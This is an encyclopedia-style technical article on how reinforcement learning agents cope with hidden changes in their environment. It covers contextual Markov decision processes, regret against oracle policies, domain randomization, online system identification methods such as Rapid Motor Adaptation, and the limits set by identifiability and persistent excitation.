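# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents to environment variation, and the limits of online system identification

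## Environment variation and why it endangers a trained agent

Robustness to environment variation is a reinforcement learning agent's ability to keep performing well when its environment differs from those it learned in. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many repetitions it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from its observations, and its return is the total reward it collects over one run of the task, called an episode. For a walking robot, the state might include the joint angles and speeds, the actions would be motor commands, and the reward might grow with the distance covered.

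A robot learning to walk falls often at first, and repeated falls can damage it. Engineers therefore commonly train the policy in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot would move, and then copy the trained policy to the real robot. The simulator needs a value for every mass, friction coefficient, motor strength and delay, and some of those values will be wrong for that robot. Training on the real robot removes the mismatch only temporarily, because joints wear, floors change and loads eventually get heavier.

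Often the agent cannot observe the difference directly. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of pretrained robot policies, gives the example of a full mug, which looks just like an empty one to a camera. A worn joint also looks like a healthy one until the robot moves it.

### The contextual Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey, build it from six parts:

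- S, the set of possible states
- A, the set of possible actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- ρ₀, the distribution from which the starting state comes
- γ, a discount factor above 0 and at most 1; below 1, it makes later rewards count for less

The word "Markov" refers to P: the next state depends on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

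J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The transition probabilities P carry the physics. If they change, the same policy produces different motion and earns a different return.

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced a model that describes a whole range of environments at once. A contextual Markov decision process is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is the set of contexts, S and A are the states and actions shared by all the environments, and M is a function that assigns to each context c an ordinary Markov decision process M(c), with its own transition probabilities Pᶜ, rewards Rᶜ and starting distribution ρ₀ᶜ. In the paper's motivating example, the context is a website visitor's age, location and device, which are hidden from the site but influence every click. For a robot, c would be a list of numbers such as payload mass,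 floor friction and motor strength, and J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in M(c). *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) still uses essentially this definition, with contexts that vary continuously, as masses and friction coefficients do.

Hallak and colleagues object to including the context c in the state, because a context that never changes during an episode would split the enlarged state space into pieces with no transitions between them. Keeping c separate also makes it clear that the unknown parts of the environment are linked, so that in their setting determining one transition determines all the others. A robot that finds out how its leg responds on one patch of ice has learned something about its response on every other patch with the same friction. An agent may therefore be able to work out its context from a short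 stretch of experience.

### Kinds of variation

Hallak's context stays fixed throughout an episode. For example, a delivery robot loaded before it sets off carries an unknown mass that stays the same for the whole trip. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) separates such contexts from ones that change while the agent acts, either on their own or in response to its states and actions. A motor that weakens as it heats up, and heats up faster the harder the policy drives it, would belong to the last group.

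The speed of change also matters. Friction in a robot's joints rises slowly with wear, so an old measurement gradually becomes inaccurate. A motor fault takes effect at once, and the agent's earlier observations no longer describe how the robot moves. Zhang and colleagues test a gradual change, in which joint friction climbs from 1.5 to 2 times its normal level, and a sudden one, in which the robot starts to carry out only 30% of each commanded movement in the middle of an episode. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) also tests a sudden change, lengthening the thigh of a simulated walker from 0.175 to 0.3 metres after the agent has learned to walk.

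In all these examples a known quantity takes a new value. The environment can also contain something that the agent's model has no quantity for. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than sixty tasks for comparing methods under disturbance, including tasks of both types. In one, the torso of a simulated robot changes from 0.3 to 0.5 in length, which a model with a torso-length parameter can represent exactly. In another, a second robot arm gets in the way of the first. No setting of mass or friction in a one-arm model will reproduce the second arm, but an agent that searches for the best-fitting values will still find some.

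### Why the average misleads, and what to compare with

If contexts come from a distribution p, the obvious goal is to find the policy with the highest average return over p. Suppose policy A earns 100 in 95% of contexts but falls and earns nothing in the other 5%, while policy B walks more carefully and earns 90 in all of them. A has the higher average, 95 against 90. Choosing A is right in a simulator, because the next episode starts with an intact robot.

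If a fall on hardware destroys the robot and every episode brings a new context, A's expected total return is slightly higher than B's for the first three episodes, but B leads from the fourth onward. A's expected total never exceeds 1,900, however long the deployment lasts, while B's grows by 90 each episode. The average over contexts is misleading here because it counts a lost robot as a single bad score and leaves out the return lost in later episodes.

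The opposite extreme is to judge a policy by its worst context and choose π to maximize the minimum of J(π, c) over the contexts considered possible. Xu and colleagues define robust reinforcement learning by this objective and cite safety-critical uses as a reason for it. Other measures fall between the two extremes, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Which measure fits depends mostly on whether the agent can recover from its failures.

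A low return in a bad context does not by itself prove that the policy is bad, since walking on ice is harder for everyone. The fair comparison is an oracle policy, one that knows the true context and acts as well as that knowledge allows. Regret is the return an agent loses against it:

Regret(π, c) = J(π*ᶜ, c) − J(π, c),

with π*ᶜ the oracle policy for context c. Hallak and colleagues add this up over many episodes and observe that, when each episode may bring a new hidden context, some loss is certain every time until the agent has identified it. Total regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however much the agent has learned about the family as a whole.

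Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of environment variation on success rates rather than returns. Under hidden changes in how strongly, accurately and promptly a robot carries out its commands, an unmodified policy succeeded in 29.2% of episodes. An oracle that knew the true changes succeeded in 82.9%, so not knowing them lowered the success rate by 53.7 points. The oracle still failed in about one episode in six, and a better estimate of the same quantities would presumably not have prevented many of those failures.

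### Measured cases

Even small differences between environments can make a trained agent perform worse. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. Their agents learned six games for six hours each, directly on the hardware. The researchers then tested each finished policy on the robot and joystick it had learned with and on a second, identically built set. The policies did worse on the second set in all six games. Since no simulator was involved, the drop came from ordinary differences between two copies of the same machine. The gap was widest in games where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept missing the ball by a small margin. In two of the games, performance improved again when the learning algorithm kept running after such a swap.

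Larger hidden changes can ruin a policy. Zhang and colleagues tested five pretrained policies on simulated manipulation tasks under eleven physical changes, including weakened joints, delayed commands and unseen loads, and average success was 27.8%. In a separate test, they made every object 100 times heavier without changing its appearance. The success rate of one policy, Cosmos Policy, fell from 98.8% to 58.0%, measured over 400 episodes. A hundredfold change is extreme, but the harm depended on the task. Averaged over the five policies, success was 49.2% in the group of tasks that require lifting an object into a basket, while in two other groups the policies still succeeded in most episodes. A badly wrong parameter can do little harm if the task hardly depends on it. The percentages do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because these policies are large models that turn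 camera images and instructions into movement, not agents that learned from reward in a simulator.

*World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Brito and McNamee, 2025) tested a reinforcement learning agent on a simulated two-legged walker whose motor strength drifted continuously, as it might with wear or temperature. The agent had first trained for a million steps without disturbance, using TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a predictive model of the environment and plans with it. Under drift, the policy as trained earned a reward of 233.42, while TD-MPC2 with continued learning earned 311.67. The paper's own method, Reflexive World Models, earned 360.56. It keeps the old policy and corrects its commands when the walker's motion departs from the model's prediction. An oracle policy would earn at least as much, so the fixed policy's regret was at least 127, more than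 a third of the reward shown to be attainable.

One remedy is to expose the agent to such disturbances in training. Domain randomization trains one policy across many randomly drawn simulator settings so that it works tolerably in all of them, without giving it the current setting as an input. *Learning When to Act* (2026) shows how well this can work for a simulated pendulum. When the pendulum's mass was redrawn between 0.6 and 1.4 times its normal value at the start of every training episode, a safety monitor's intervention rate at 0.7 times the normal mass fell from 30.48% to zero. However, the test mass was well inside the training range, and a single cautious policy was evidently good enough for that whole range.

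The results for motor strength are less reassuring. Brito and McNamee repeated their comparison after training the baselines on the same randomized disturbances they would later face. While a disturbance was active, the median normalized reward was 0.115 for the fixed policy, 0.360 for TD-MPC2 and 0.600 for Reflexive World Models. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest average reward that the fixed policy itself reached in each cycle of disturbance and rest, so that policy's score near zero is partly a result of the normalization and does not mean that it lost almost 90% of its reward. The gap between the other two methods is more informative, although the evidence comes from the inventors of Reflexive World Models and covers only motor strength. With the disturbance switched off, the TD-MPC2 agent that had trained with disturbances earned more than Reflexive World Models.

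*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the missing information. Two policies trained on the same distribution of damaged joints, but only one received joint health as an input. The uninformed policy performed consistently worse, so training on many contexts did not make up for not knowing the current one. Compared with a controller trained on undamaged joints, the informed policy's returns were 22.5% to 72.4% higher on tasks with a simulated figure called Walker, up to 191.6% higher for the four-legged robot Go2, and up to 250.1% higher for the two-legged Cassie.

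### Three responses

The most direct response is to estimate the missing context during deployment from recent states, actions and outcomes, and to act on the estimate. Engineers call this online system identification. It can recover most of the reward an oracle would earn, provided that the agent gets the evidence before it does something it cannot undo.

A designer can also choose a robust policy without identifying the true context. Such a policy performs acceptably in every context in a set but sacrifices some performance in the easy ones. Hallak and colleagues suggested planning for the worst case when episodes are too short to reveal the context. Robust training is not always enough. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most of the methods neared failure under larger increases in the mass of the cart under an inverted pendulum, and the paper's own robust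 method also performed worse.

The remaining option is to train the agent in advance to adapt. The agent trains in many environments, as in domain randomization, but its policy also receives its own recent history and learns to change its behaviour in response. Such a meta-learned policy may never explicitly estimate mass or friction, and its behaviour in a new environment depends heavily on the environments used in training.

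## How online system identification works

A robot's commands and the movements that follow them carry information about its context, even if no sensor measures the context directly. If a net force of 10 newtons makes a block speed up by 2 metres per second every second, its mass must be 5 kilograms. Engineers traditionally make such inferences offline. The review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Engineers run test movements designed to expose errors in the simulator, then search for the parameter values that best reproduce the recorded motion. Online system identification has to use whatever movements the task produces.

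### A universal policy and an estimator

*Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) presented an early version of online system identification for reinforcement learning. It used two neural networks, both trained entirely in simulation. One is a universal policy, π(s, c), which takes the state s and the context c as inputs. The other estimates the context from the last few steps of movement. At deployment, the policy uses this estimate in place of the true context.

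During training, the simulator draws a context at random, feeds its value to the universal policy and runs the task. Trust region policy optimization, a standard algorithm, then updates the policy to earn more reward. Hallak's objection to including the context in the state is not a problem here, because the simulator draws each new context itself. Yu and colleagues had first tried training separate policies for different contexts and fitting one network to all of them. This approach generalized poorly because, on many tasks, a small change in a parameter sometimes required a drastically different policy.

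The estimator, φ, receives a short history h made up of the current state and the three preceding states and actions. Three is the minimum for capturing dynamics in which forces act on acceleration. Because the simulator knows the true context behind every recorded history, training is ordinary regression. Over a collection B of histories hᵢ with true contexts cᵢ, the training procedure looks for the network weights θ that minimize the squared error

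L(θ) = Σᵢ ‖φ_θ(hᵢ) − cᵢ‖².

Covering every possible movement would take an impractical amount of data. Yu and colleagues collected only movements that the universal policy makes while doing its task, because the estimator will have to interpret those.

At deployment the two networks run in a loop:

1. The estimator reads the recent history and outputs an estimate, ĉₜ = φ_θ(hₜ).
2. The universal policy chooses an action as if the estimate were true, aₜ = π(sₜ, ĉₜ).
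3. The robot carries out the action, and the newest state and action replace the oldest ones in the history.
4. The loop starts again at the next time step.

Because the history is so short, the estimate can change within a few steps of a change in the floor. However, the loop does not measure how reliable the estimate is, so the policy relies on a poor estimate as much as on a good one. Training also never rewarded the universal policy for taking actions that would reveal the context, because it was always given the true context.

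### Why the first version performed badly

At first, the combined system did much worse than the universal policy given the true context. Yu and colleagues traced the failure to the estimator's training data. The policy had always received the simulator's true context while the data was recorded, so the data contained no examples of the policy acting on a wrong context.

Suppose a one-legged robot hops on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, but the estimator outputs 0.9. The policy pushes off as it would on a floor with more grip, and the foot slips. The estimator's training data contain no such slip, because a policy that received the correct value would have pushed differently. The next estimate is therefore based on an unfamiliar history and may well be worse, causing another unsuitable action. A small initial error can grow this way until the robot falls.

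Yu and colleagues addressed such mismatches by including them in the training data. They ran the universal policy on the estimator's output while the simulator used the true context. They then labelled the resulting histories with the true context, added them to the earlier ones and retrained the estimator with the same loss, keeping the universal policy fixed. In each round, they sampled 30 contexts and recorded five seconds of movement for each. After three to five rounds, performance came close to that of the universal policy with the true context, and the published experiments all used five.

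### Results on four simulated tasks

The comparison in each task was an oracle policy: the same universal policy with the true context as its input.

- In the first task, a moving cart balanced two linked poles, each half a metre long. The hidden parameter shifted the lower pole's centre of mass by up to 0.6 metres in either direction.
- A robot arm had to throw a block of unknown mass to a height of 2 metres but no higher.
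- A one-legged hopper had to travel as fast as possible without falling, on a floor with unknown friction between 0.3 and 1.0.
- A cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. Both the pole's length (0.2 to 0.8 metres) and the mass at its tip (0.1 to 1.0 kilograms) were unknown, and the estimator also had to supply the velocities, which made four unknown numbers.

The system with estimated contexts performed nearly as well as the oracle policy in all four tasks. On the hopper task, even the oracle policy performed well only for friction between about 0.6 and 1.0, so a better estimate would not have helped much on more slippery floors.

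Another hopper test isolates the value of identification more clearly. The track had a friction coefficient of 0.9 except between 20 and 30 metres, where it took a different value. Neither network had trained on friction that changed during a run. The universal policy did worse with its friction input fixed at 0.9 than with estimated friction, and the two versions differed only in that input. The version with estimated friction matched the oracle policy and sometimes beat it. It also beat the oracle policy outside the training range, so this oracle was not an upper limit on performance, even though it received the true friction value.

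These experiments used a deterministic policy and simulator, at most four unknown parameters, and no physical robot. Yu and colleagues named delays in sensing and action, and larger sets of parameters, as open problems.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applied a related design to a physical robot, the four-legged Unitree A1, which weighs about 12 kilograms. The method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, also has a policy that depends on the context and a network that works from recent history. The main difference is what the network estimates.

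In simulation, 17 numbers describe the environment: three for the payload's mass and position, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the local height of the terrain. An encoder network E compresses this list e into a latent vector z = E(e), an internal summary of eight numbers, none of which has to correspond to a particular physical quantity. The base policy receives z, the robot's previous action and 30 numbers describing its state, and outputs target angles for the twelve joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the base policy together, so the encoder learns to keep the information that helps the robot earn reward. This stage took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or roughly a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

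The real robot has no access to e, so a second network, the adaptation module, estimates z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. It trains by regression in simulation, minimizing ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is its estimate. Kumar and colleagues avoided the 2017 problem from the start by running the base policy on the adaptation module's own estimates and pairing the resulting histories with the true z. Because the module began untrained and its first estimates were useless, the data included plenty of bad walking.

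On the robot, the base policy runs 100 times per second and the adaptation module only 10 times per second. The base policy uses the latest estimate, so it typically takes about ten actions on each one. This works because friction and payload usually change much more slowly than the position of a leg. The split also saves computation. A single policy that read the whole history at every step could run only 10 times per second on the A1's computer, and it walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation.

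The robot then walked outdoors without further training. It did not fail in any trial on sand, mud or dirt, and it succeeded in 80% of trials on a cement pile and a pebble pile, and in 70% of trials down the stairs of a hiking trail. Indoors, it carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate. With the adaptation module switched off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms but did not move forward. The indoor figures come from five trials per condition, or only two where a method failed badly, so small differences between them mean little.

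In one test of this adaptation, the researchers covered the robot's feet in plastic and had it cross an oily sheet, which it managed in 90% of runs. In a recorded run, the robot began to slip after about two seconds, and two of the eight latent numbers changed. The gait then largely regained its rhythm, with higher torque at the knee. The latent numbers did not return to their old values, which is what one would expect if they reflected the slippery floor and not just the stumble.

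In a larger comparison in simulation, the environment's parameters changed at random during each episode, with a 1% probability at each step, or about once per second on average. Each figure covers three separately trained policies, with 1,000 episodes per policy.

| Policy | What it receives about the context | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle policy | True latent vector | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | Latent vector estimated from history | 73.5% |
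| Domain randomization | Nothing | 62.4% |
| Explicit identification | Estimates of the 17 original numbers | 56.5% |
| Base policy without the adaptation module | No estimate | 52.1% |
| Offline tuning | Latent vector fitted to earlier test runs | 41.7% |

The adaptation module closed almost 90% of the gap between the base policy alone and the oracle policy. Offline tuning did worst because the environment kept changing before the fitting could catch up. Surprisingly, explicit identification, the approach most similar to the 2017 method, did worse than a policy that did no identification.

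### Explicit and latent estimates

An explicit estimate consists of physical quantities, such as a payload of 3 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues concluded from their comparison that estimating all of these was difficult and unnecessary. They gave two reasons why a latent vector is easier to estimate. Different parameters can have identical effects on what the robot observes, and the compression can merge them into one number. The estimate also does not need to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action. Explicit regression is trained to match the physical values, so if the loss weights all 17 numbers equally, an error in the strength of a motor that hardly matters for walking counts as much as an equally large error in friction.

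Latent vectors have practical disadvantages. An engineer can check an estimated payload against a scale, or make the robot stop when the estimate exceeds the robot's rated load, but cannot do either with an entry of a latent vector. A latent vector is also tied to the policy that trained with it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a learned policy can use the latent vector directly, whereas a controller built on a physical model needs physical estimates or corrections.

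Later experiments gave better results for explicit estimation. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) added an explicit estimator to an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment. On five simulated tasks with one or two hidden parameters each, the estimates came within 5% of the true values after a few steps, and average reward was 41% higher than for the next best method. The advantage was especially large where the reward depended on the hidden parameter, as when a robot arm had to put heavy objects on the left and light ones on the right. Byrd and colleagues also tested a version of Rapid Motor Adaptation, which earned the lowest average reward of the methods compared. They suspect that it needed more training, since every method trained for only 2 million steps and Kumar and colleagues had used 1.2 billion. Their version also learned to match the hidden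 parameters themselves, so the result is weak evidence about how well latent vectors work.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison because it tests both kinds of estimate with the same pretrained policy. The hidden changes were restrictions on the joints' range of movement and extra mass on the trunk. In simulation, both versions came close to the oracle policy and outperformed a policy that turned history directly into actions. The two versions partly overlapped, since even the latent one estimated trunk mass in physical units.

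For the physical robot, a Unitree Go2, Li and colleagues chose the explicit version because they could inspect its estimates during a trial. After a sudden change, the estimates settled within about 0.4 seconds. With its front right leg restricted to 0.3 of its normal range, the robot succeeded in eight of ten trials, compared with two for the same policy without adaptation. With a 5-kilogram load, it succeeded in five of ten, compared with none without adaptation. With the leg restricted further, to 0.1 of its range, the robot succeeded in only three of ten.

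Explicit estimation can also make performance worse. *TAM* (Son, Shkurti and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a real Franka Panda robot arm against the paper's own method, the Torque Adaptation Module, which summarizes up to 12 seconds of history in a latent vector and uses it to correct the torque commands. The explicit method estimated physical parameters with a particle filter, which keeps many candidate values and favours those that best explain the data. When the arm had to balance a ball on a plate and move it to a series of targets, the two methods performed about equally well, reaching 13.1 and 13.6 targets per run, compared with 8.8 without adaptation. When the arm had to flip a cube, it succeeded 50% of the time without adaptation, 34% with explicit estimation and 72% with the latent method. Son and colleagues suggest that the flip was too short and involved too much contact, so the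 observed motion mixed the effects of the robot's own parameters with forces from the cube.

Together, these studies suggest that explicit estimates work well when only a few quantities are unknown and each clearly affects the motion. Li's trunk mass and joint limits met these conditions, but the cube flip and the 17 numbers in the Rapid Motor Adaptation comparison, which changed about once per second, did not.

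### What has followed

Both methods are several years old, but their main components are still in use. *Physical AI* describes estimation from a history window of 50 steps, or half a second. Bao and colleagues report that several leading walking systems combine a latent estimate from history with a "student" policy, trained to imitate a teacher with full access to the simulator's state.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, also begin with a network that estimates a latent vector from history, much as in Rapid Motor Adaptation. But they argue that such networks recover the underlying physics poorly under severe disturbance. For conditions outside the training range, they therefore collect data on the real robot, use it to correct a learned model of the dynamics and retrain the policy inside that model. This moves their method back towards offline identification.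 Other researchers have dropped the separate estimator. In *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), for example, the policy adapts using several seconds of its own memory.

The 2017 fix is also still in use. Son and colleagues first trained their module on movements made without its corrections, then retrained it on simulated movements that included them. After retraining, recovery from an abrupt change in the simulated robot took 1.7 seconds instead of 4.6.

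### Five conditions for identifying and then acting

With online system identification, an agent should perform almost as well as an oracle policy if recent experience reveals the context soon enough and safely enough, and if training has prepared the agent for that context and for small errors in the estimate. Designers can test much of this in simulation, but more simulation cannot establish whether the real environment resembles the simulated ones.

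1. The history distinguishes contexts that call for different actions. Two contexts with the same best action can remain confused at no cost, which is why a latent vector can afford to merge them. Where the best actions differ, the movements must respond to the parameter that matters. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) illustrates the problem offline. Its basic method underperformed on a task of controlling the body's orientation, probably because the recorded movements had not sufficiently excited the relevant parameters. A version that actively sought informative movements beat all the baselines. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) pursues the same goal by designing movements that make the effects of different parameters easier to tell apart.

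2. It does so in time. The 0.4 seconds that Li's estimator needed is fast enough only if the robot can stay upright for that long on the old estimate. Son and colleagues' module typically waits about half a second before making its first correction, and until then the robot runs unadapted. The time available depends on the task, and it ends at commitment, the first action after which no safe continuation remains if a still plausible context is the true one.

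3. The agent can gather the evidence without unacceptable risk. Yu's simulated hopper met this condition automatically, because a simulated fall costs nothing. On hardware, Kumar and colleagues considered even three to five minutes of data collection potentially infeasible, since a robot that cannot yet walk on a new surface may damage itself by falling. Their method needs no separate collection phase, but it does not remove the risk entirely. On the oily sheet, the latent vector changed only once the robot had begun to slip.

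4. The real environment lies within or near the training family. The estimator can only express what it has learned to express, whether as physical quantities or as a latent vector. Li's 5-kilogram load was within the range of −3 to +7 kilograms used to train the policy. If the cause of a change is missing from training altogether, the network still outputs an estimate. Son and colleagues warn that their module may mistake unfamiliar contact forces for a fault in the robot's own parameters.

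5. The policy acts acceptably on the error that remains. In the notation of regret, the return J(π(·, ĉ), c) of a policy that acts on the estimate ĉ must stay close enough to the oracle's return J(π*ᶜ, c). A small error in ĉ does not guarantee a small loss. Yu and colleagues had found that neighbouring contexts sometimes need drastically different policies, and near such a boundary even an accurate estimate can select the wrong behaviour. Their universal policy had trained only on exact contexts, so it had no practice in hedging against such errors, although a designer can also retrain the policy on imperfect estimates.

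## When experience cannot tell environments apart

Different contexts sometimes produce the same experience for an agent. If a cart on a frictionless track has twice the mass and a motor twice as strong, it accelerates as before, and the change can't be detected from any record of its commands and positions. Failing to detect it does no harm, because the same commands still work. Harm arises when two contexts look alike under the agent's current policy but require different actions.

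### Identifiability depends on the policy

A definition comes from Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*. Let h be the history of states, actions and rewards up to some step, and let P^{c,π}(h) be the probability distribution over such histories when policy π acts in context c. The context c is non-identifiable under π if there is another context c′ with

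P^{c,π}(h) = P^{c′,π}(h).

If a policy produces the same distribution of experience in environments c and c′, no estimator can do better than guess between them, however large its network. Repeating the episode with the same policy doesn't help, because every repetition draws from that same distribution.

The definition includes the policy π because the agent's actions determine what it observes. No policy produces a history that separates the cart's mass from its motor strength, so measuring them separately takes another instrument, such as a scale. Other pairs of contexts look alike only under the agent's current behavior, and the agent could tell them apart by acting differently.

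On a real robot the two distributions are seldom exactly equal, but they can be so close that an episode ends before the difference shows. Xie and colleagues suggest measuring identifiability through the agent's belief, a probability distribution over contexts that the agent updates as data arrive. A belief that stays spread over many contexts indicates poor identifiability, and in the extreme case the data do not change the belief at all.

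An estimator trained on squared error outputs a single estimate, without showing how widely the plausible contexts vary. When a history fits several contexts, the estimate that minimizes expected error is their probability-weighted average. If a history fits an unloaded robot and one carrying 4 kilograms equally well, the estimate is 2 kilograms, even if no robot in the family carries a 2-kilogram load.

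### A feedback example

A small linear system shows how a policy can make its own environment unidentifiable. Suppose a robot balances upright, with x as its tilt and u as the corrective command. One time step later the tilt is

x′ = a x + b u.

The number a describes what the tilt does without correction (above 1, it grows), and b describes how strongly the command acts. The agent knows neither. Its policy is to push back in proportion to the tilt, u = −k x, where k is the gain. Substituting this into the equation gives

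x′ = (a − b k) x.

The history therefore depends on a and b only through the combination a − bk. Take a slow system with a = 1.2 and b = 1, and a fast one with a = 3.2 and b = 3:

| Gain k | Slow system (a = 1.2, b = 1) | Fast system (a = 3.2, b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x′ = 0.2 x | x′ = 0.2 x |
| 0.9 | x′ = 0.3 x | x′ = 0.5 x |
| 0.5 | x′ = 0.7 x | x′ = 1.7 x |

At a gain of 1, the slow and fast systems are indistinguishable, and both balance well. If the agent halves the gain to save power, the slow system still returns to upright, but in the fast system the tilt grows by 70% per step, so a 1-degree tilt exceeds 14 degrees after five steps.

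Far more than two systems fit the data, because every system with a = 0.2 + b produces the same history at a gain of 1. At a gain of 0.5, those with b above 1.6 diverge, so even a year of recordings at the old gain would not show whether the new one is safe. Random bumps would not help, because they change the tilt and the policy then changes the command in exact proportion. An agent that wrongly believes it is in the slow system predicts x′ = 0.2 x and observes x′ = 0.2 x, so it has no reason to doubt its estimate until it changes the gain.

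Trained policies rarely make the command strictly proportional to the tilt. Without that proportionality, a and b affect the history separately, so they can be told apart in principle. But a smooth policy is nearly linear for small deviations, and a well-balanced robot makes only small deviations, so a and b are likely to remain hard to tell apart in practice.

### Persistent excitation

Finding the two unknowns a and b takes two independent equations. Each time step gives one equation, x′ = a x + b u, but when u = −x, every step gives the same equation, a − b = 0.2, multiplied by a different x. Persistent excitation requires the inputs to keep varying enough for the data to determine every unknown parameter.

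Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, give a test that an engineer can apply to recorded data. In a discrete-time version, the engineer stacks the state and input at each step into a vector z = (x, u) and sums the matrices z zᵀ over the run. The run is informative if the sum has full rank, meaning that the data span the combined space of states and inputs. If the state and input are scalars and u = −k x, the sum is Σx² times the matrix with rows (1, −k) and (−k, k²). The determinant of this matrix is k² − k·k = 0, so the run fails the test for every fixed gain k.

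A related test uses only the input, so it can be applied before any experiment. For a system with one state variable, the input fails if some fixed linear relation links each command to the next. At a gain of 1, and without noise, the input fails because each command is 0.2 times the previous one. A sequence of irregular commands would pass.

A second reason a well-controlled system produces poor data is that its deviations quickly become too small to measure. After five steps at a gain of 1, the tilt is down to 0.03% of its starting value, which is smaller than the noise in any real sensor. A robot that wobbles gives an estimator much more information. Training therefore somewhat hinders estimation, since it rewards the policy for removing the deviations from which the estimator could learn.

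### How much deliberate excitation helps

The usual remedy is to add a small test signal e to the command, so that u = −x + e. The balancing robot then follows x′ = 0.2 x + b e. Its response to e reveals b, which in turn determines a.

Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, calculate how much data such an experiment needs when noise disturbs a linear system and the agent has a finite list of candidates for it. At each step, take the difference between what the true system and a rival candidate predict, square it and divide by the variance of the noise. For any algorithm that guarantees an error probability of at most δ, the expected total over the run must reach at least

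2 ln(1 / (2.4 δ)),

which is about 4.24 for an error probability of 5%.

The predictions for the slow and fast systems differ by 2(x + u). When u = −x, the difference is zero at every step, so the total never reaches 4.24. With the test signal, the difference is 2e. If the noise in the tilt has variance 1 and the test signal has a standard deviation of 0.1, each step adds 0.04 to the total on average, and the agent needs at least 106 steps. Tripling the signal cuts the minimum to 12 steps, but it also raises the variance of the tilt in the fast system by 81%, compared with 9% for the weaker signal. The test signal may therefore be dangerous on a robot near its limits.

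Identifying a system is easier when it is known to be one of a finite list of candidates. Ordinary persistent excitation requires variation in every direction, because any parameter might be wrong. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough for a finite list, since the inputs only have to distinguish the true system from the other candidates. For example, if everything about a robot is known except which of three payloads it carries, it doesn't need to move every joint to identify the payload.

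Designing the inputs carefully often helps less than expected. In one example, a single entry of the system is either 0.1 or 0.2, and the lower bound shows that random inputs are as good as the best possible design. If d inputs unrelated to that entry are added, random excitation spreads its power over all d + 1 inputs, so with nine irrelevant inputs only a tenth of the power is useful. Where noise contributes little information of its own, the random experiment then needs about ten times as much data. Designed excitation therefore helps mainly when a robot has many actuators and the uncertainty concerns only a few of them. The best design also depends on the true system, which the agent doesn't know, so one algorithm designs each new input around its current estimate of the system.

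Needing test signals can increase an agent's regret over a long deployment. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* analyses a linear control problem with a risk-sensitive objective. If an identifiability assumption holds, an algorithm that acts only on its least-squares estimate has a regret bound that grows roughly as log N over N episodes. Without the assumption, the proposed algorithm adds exploration noise, and its bound grows roughly as √N. Between 100 and 10,000 episodes, log N doubles while √N increases tenfold. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the extra regret is unavoidable.

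### What no command can reveal

Some parameters stay hidden however the agent varies its commands. Consider a vehicle whose commands affect only its forward speed v, and which can also sway sideways by an amount s:

v′ = 0.5 v + θ s + u
s′ = ψ s

If the vehicle starts without any sway, s remains zero. The unknown numbers θ and ψ then multiply zero at every step, so no sequence of forward commands will reveal them. They begin to affect the motion at the first sideways bump. With ψ = 0.5 the sway dies out, and with ψ = 1.5 it grows until the vehicle tips over.

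Classical theory avoids this case by assuming controllability, which means that the commands can move the system to any state. Ulusarslan and colleagues drop the assumption and work out what an experiment can still determine. They define the visible subspace as the span of

x₀, B, A x₀, A B, A² x₀, A² B, …

where x₀ is the starting state, the matrix A describes how the system evolves on its own, and B describes how commands enter. The vehicle's visible subspace contains forward speed and nothing else. Every system consistent with an informative experiment must agree on B and on the dynamics inside this subspace. Outside it the dynamics can be anything. If the state has n dimensions and the visible subspace has m, then n(n − m) numbers remain free, which for the vehicle gives two, θ and ψ.

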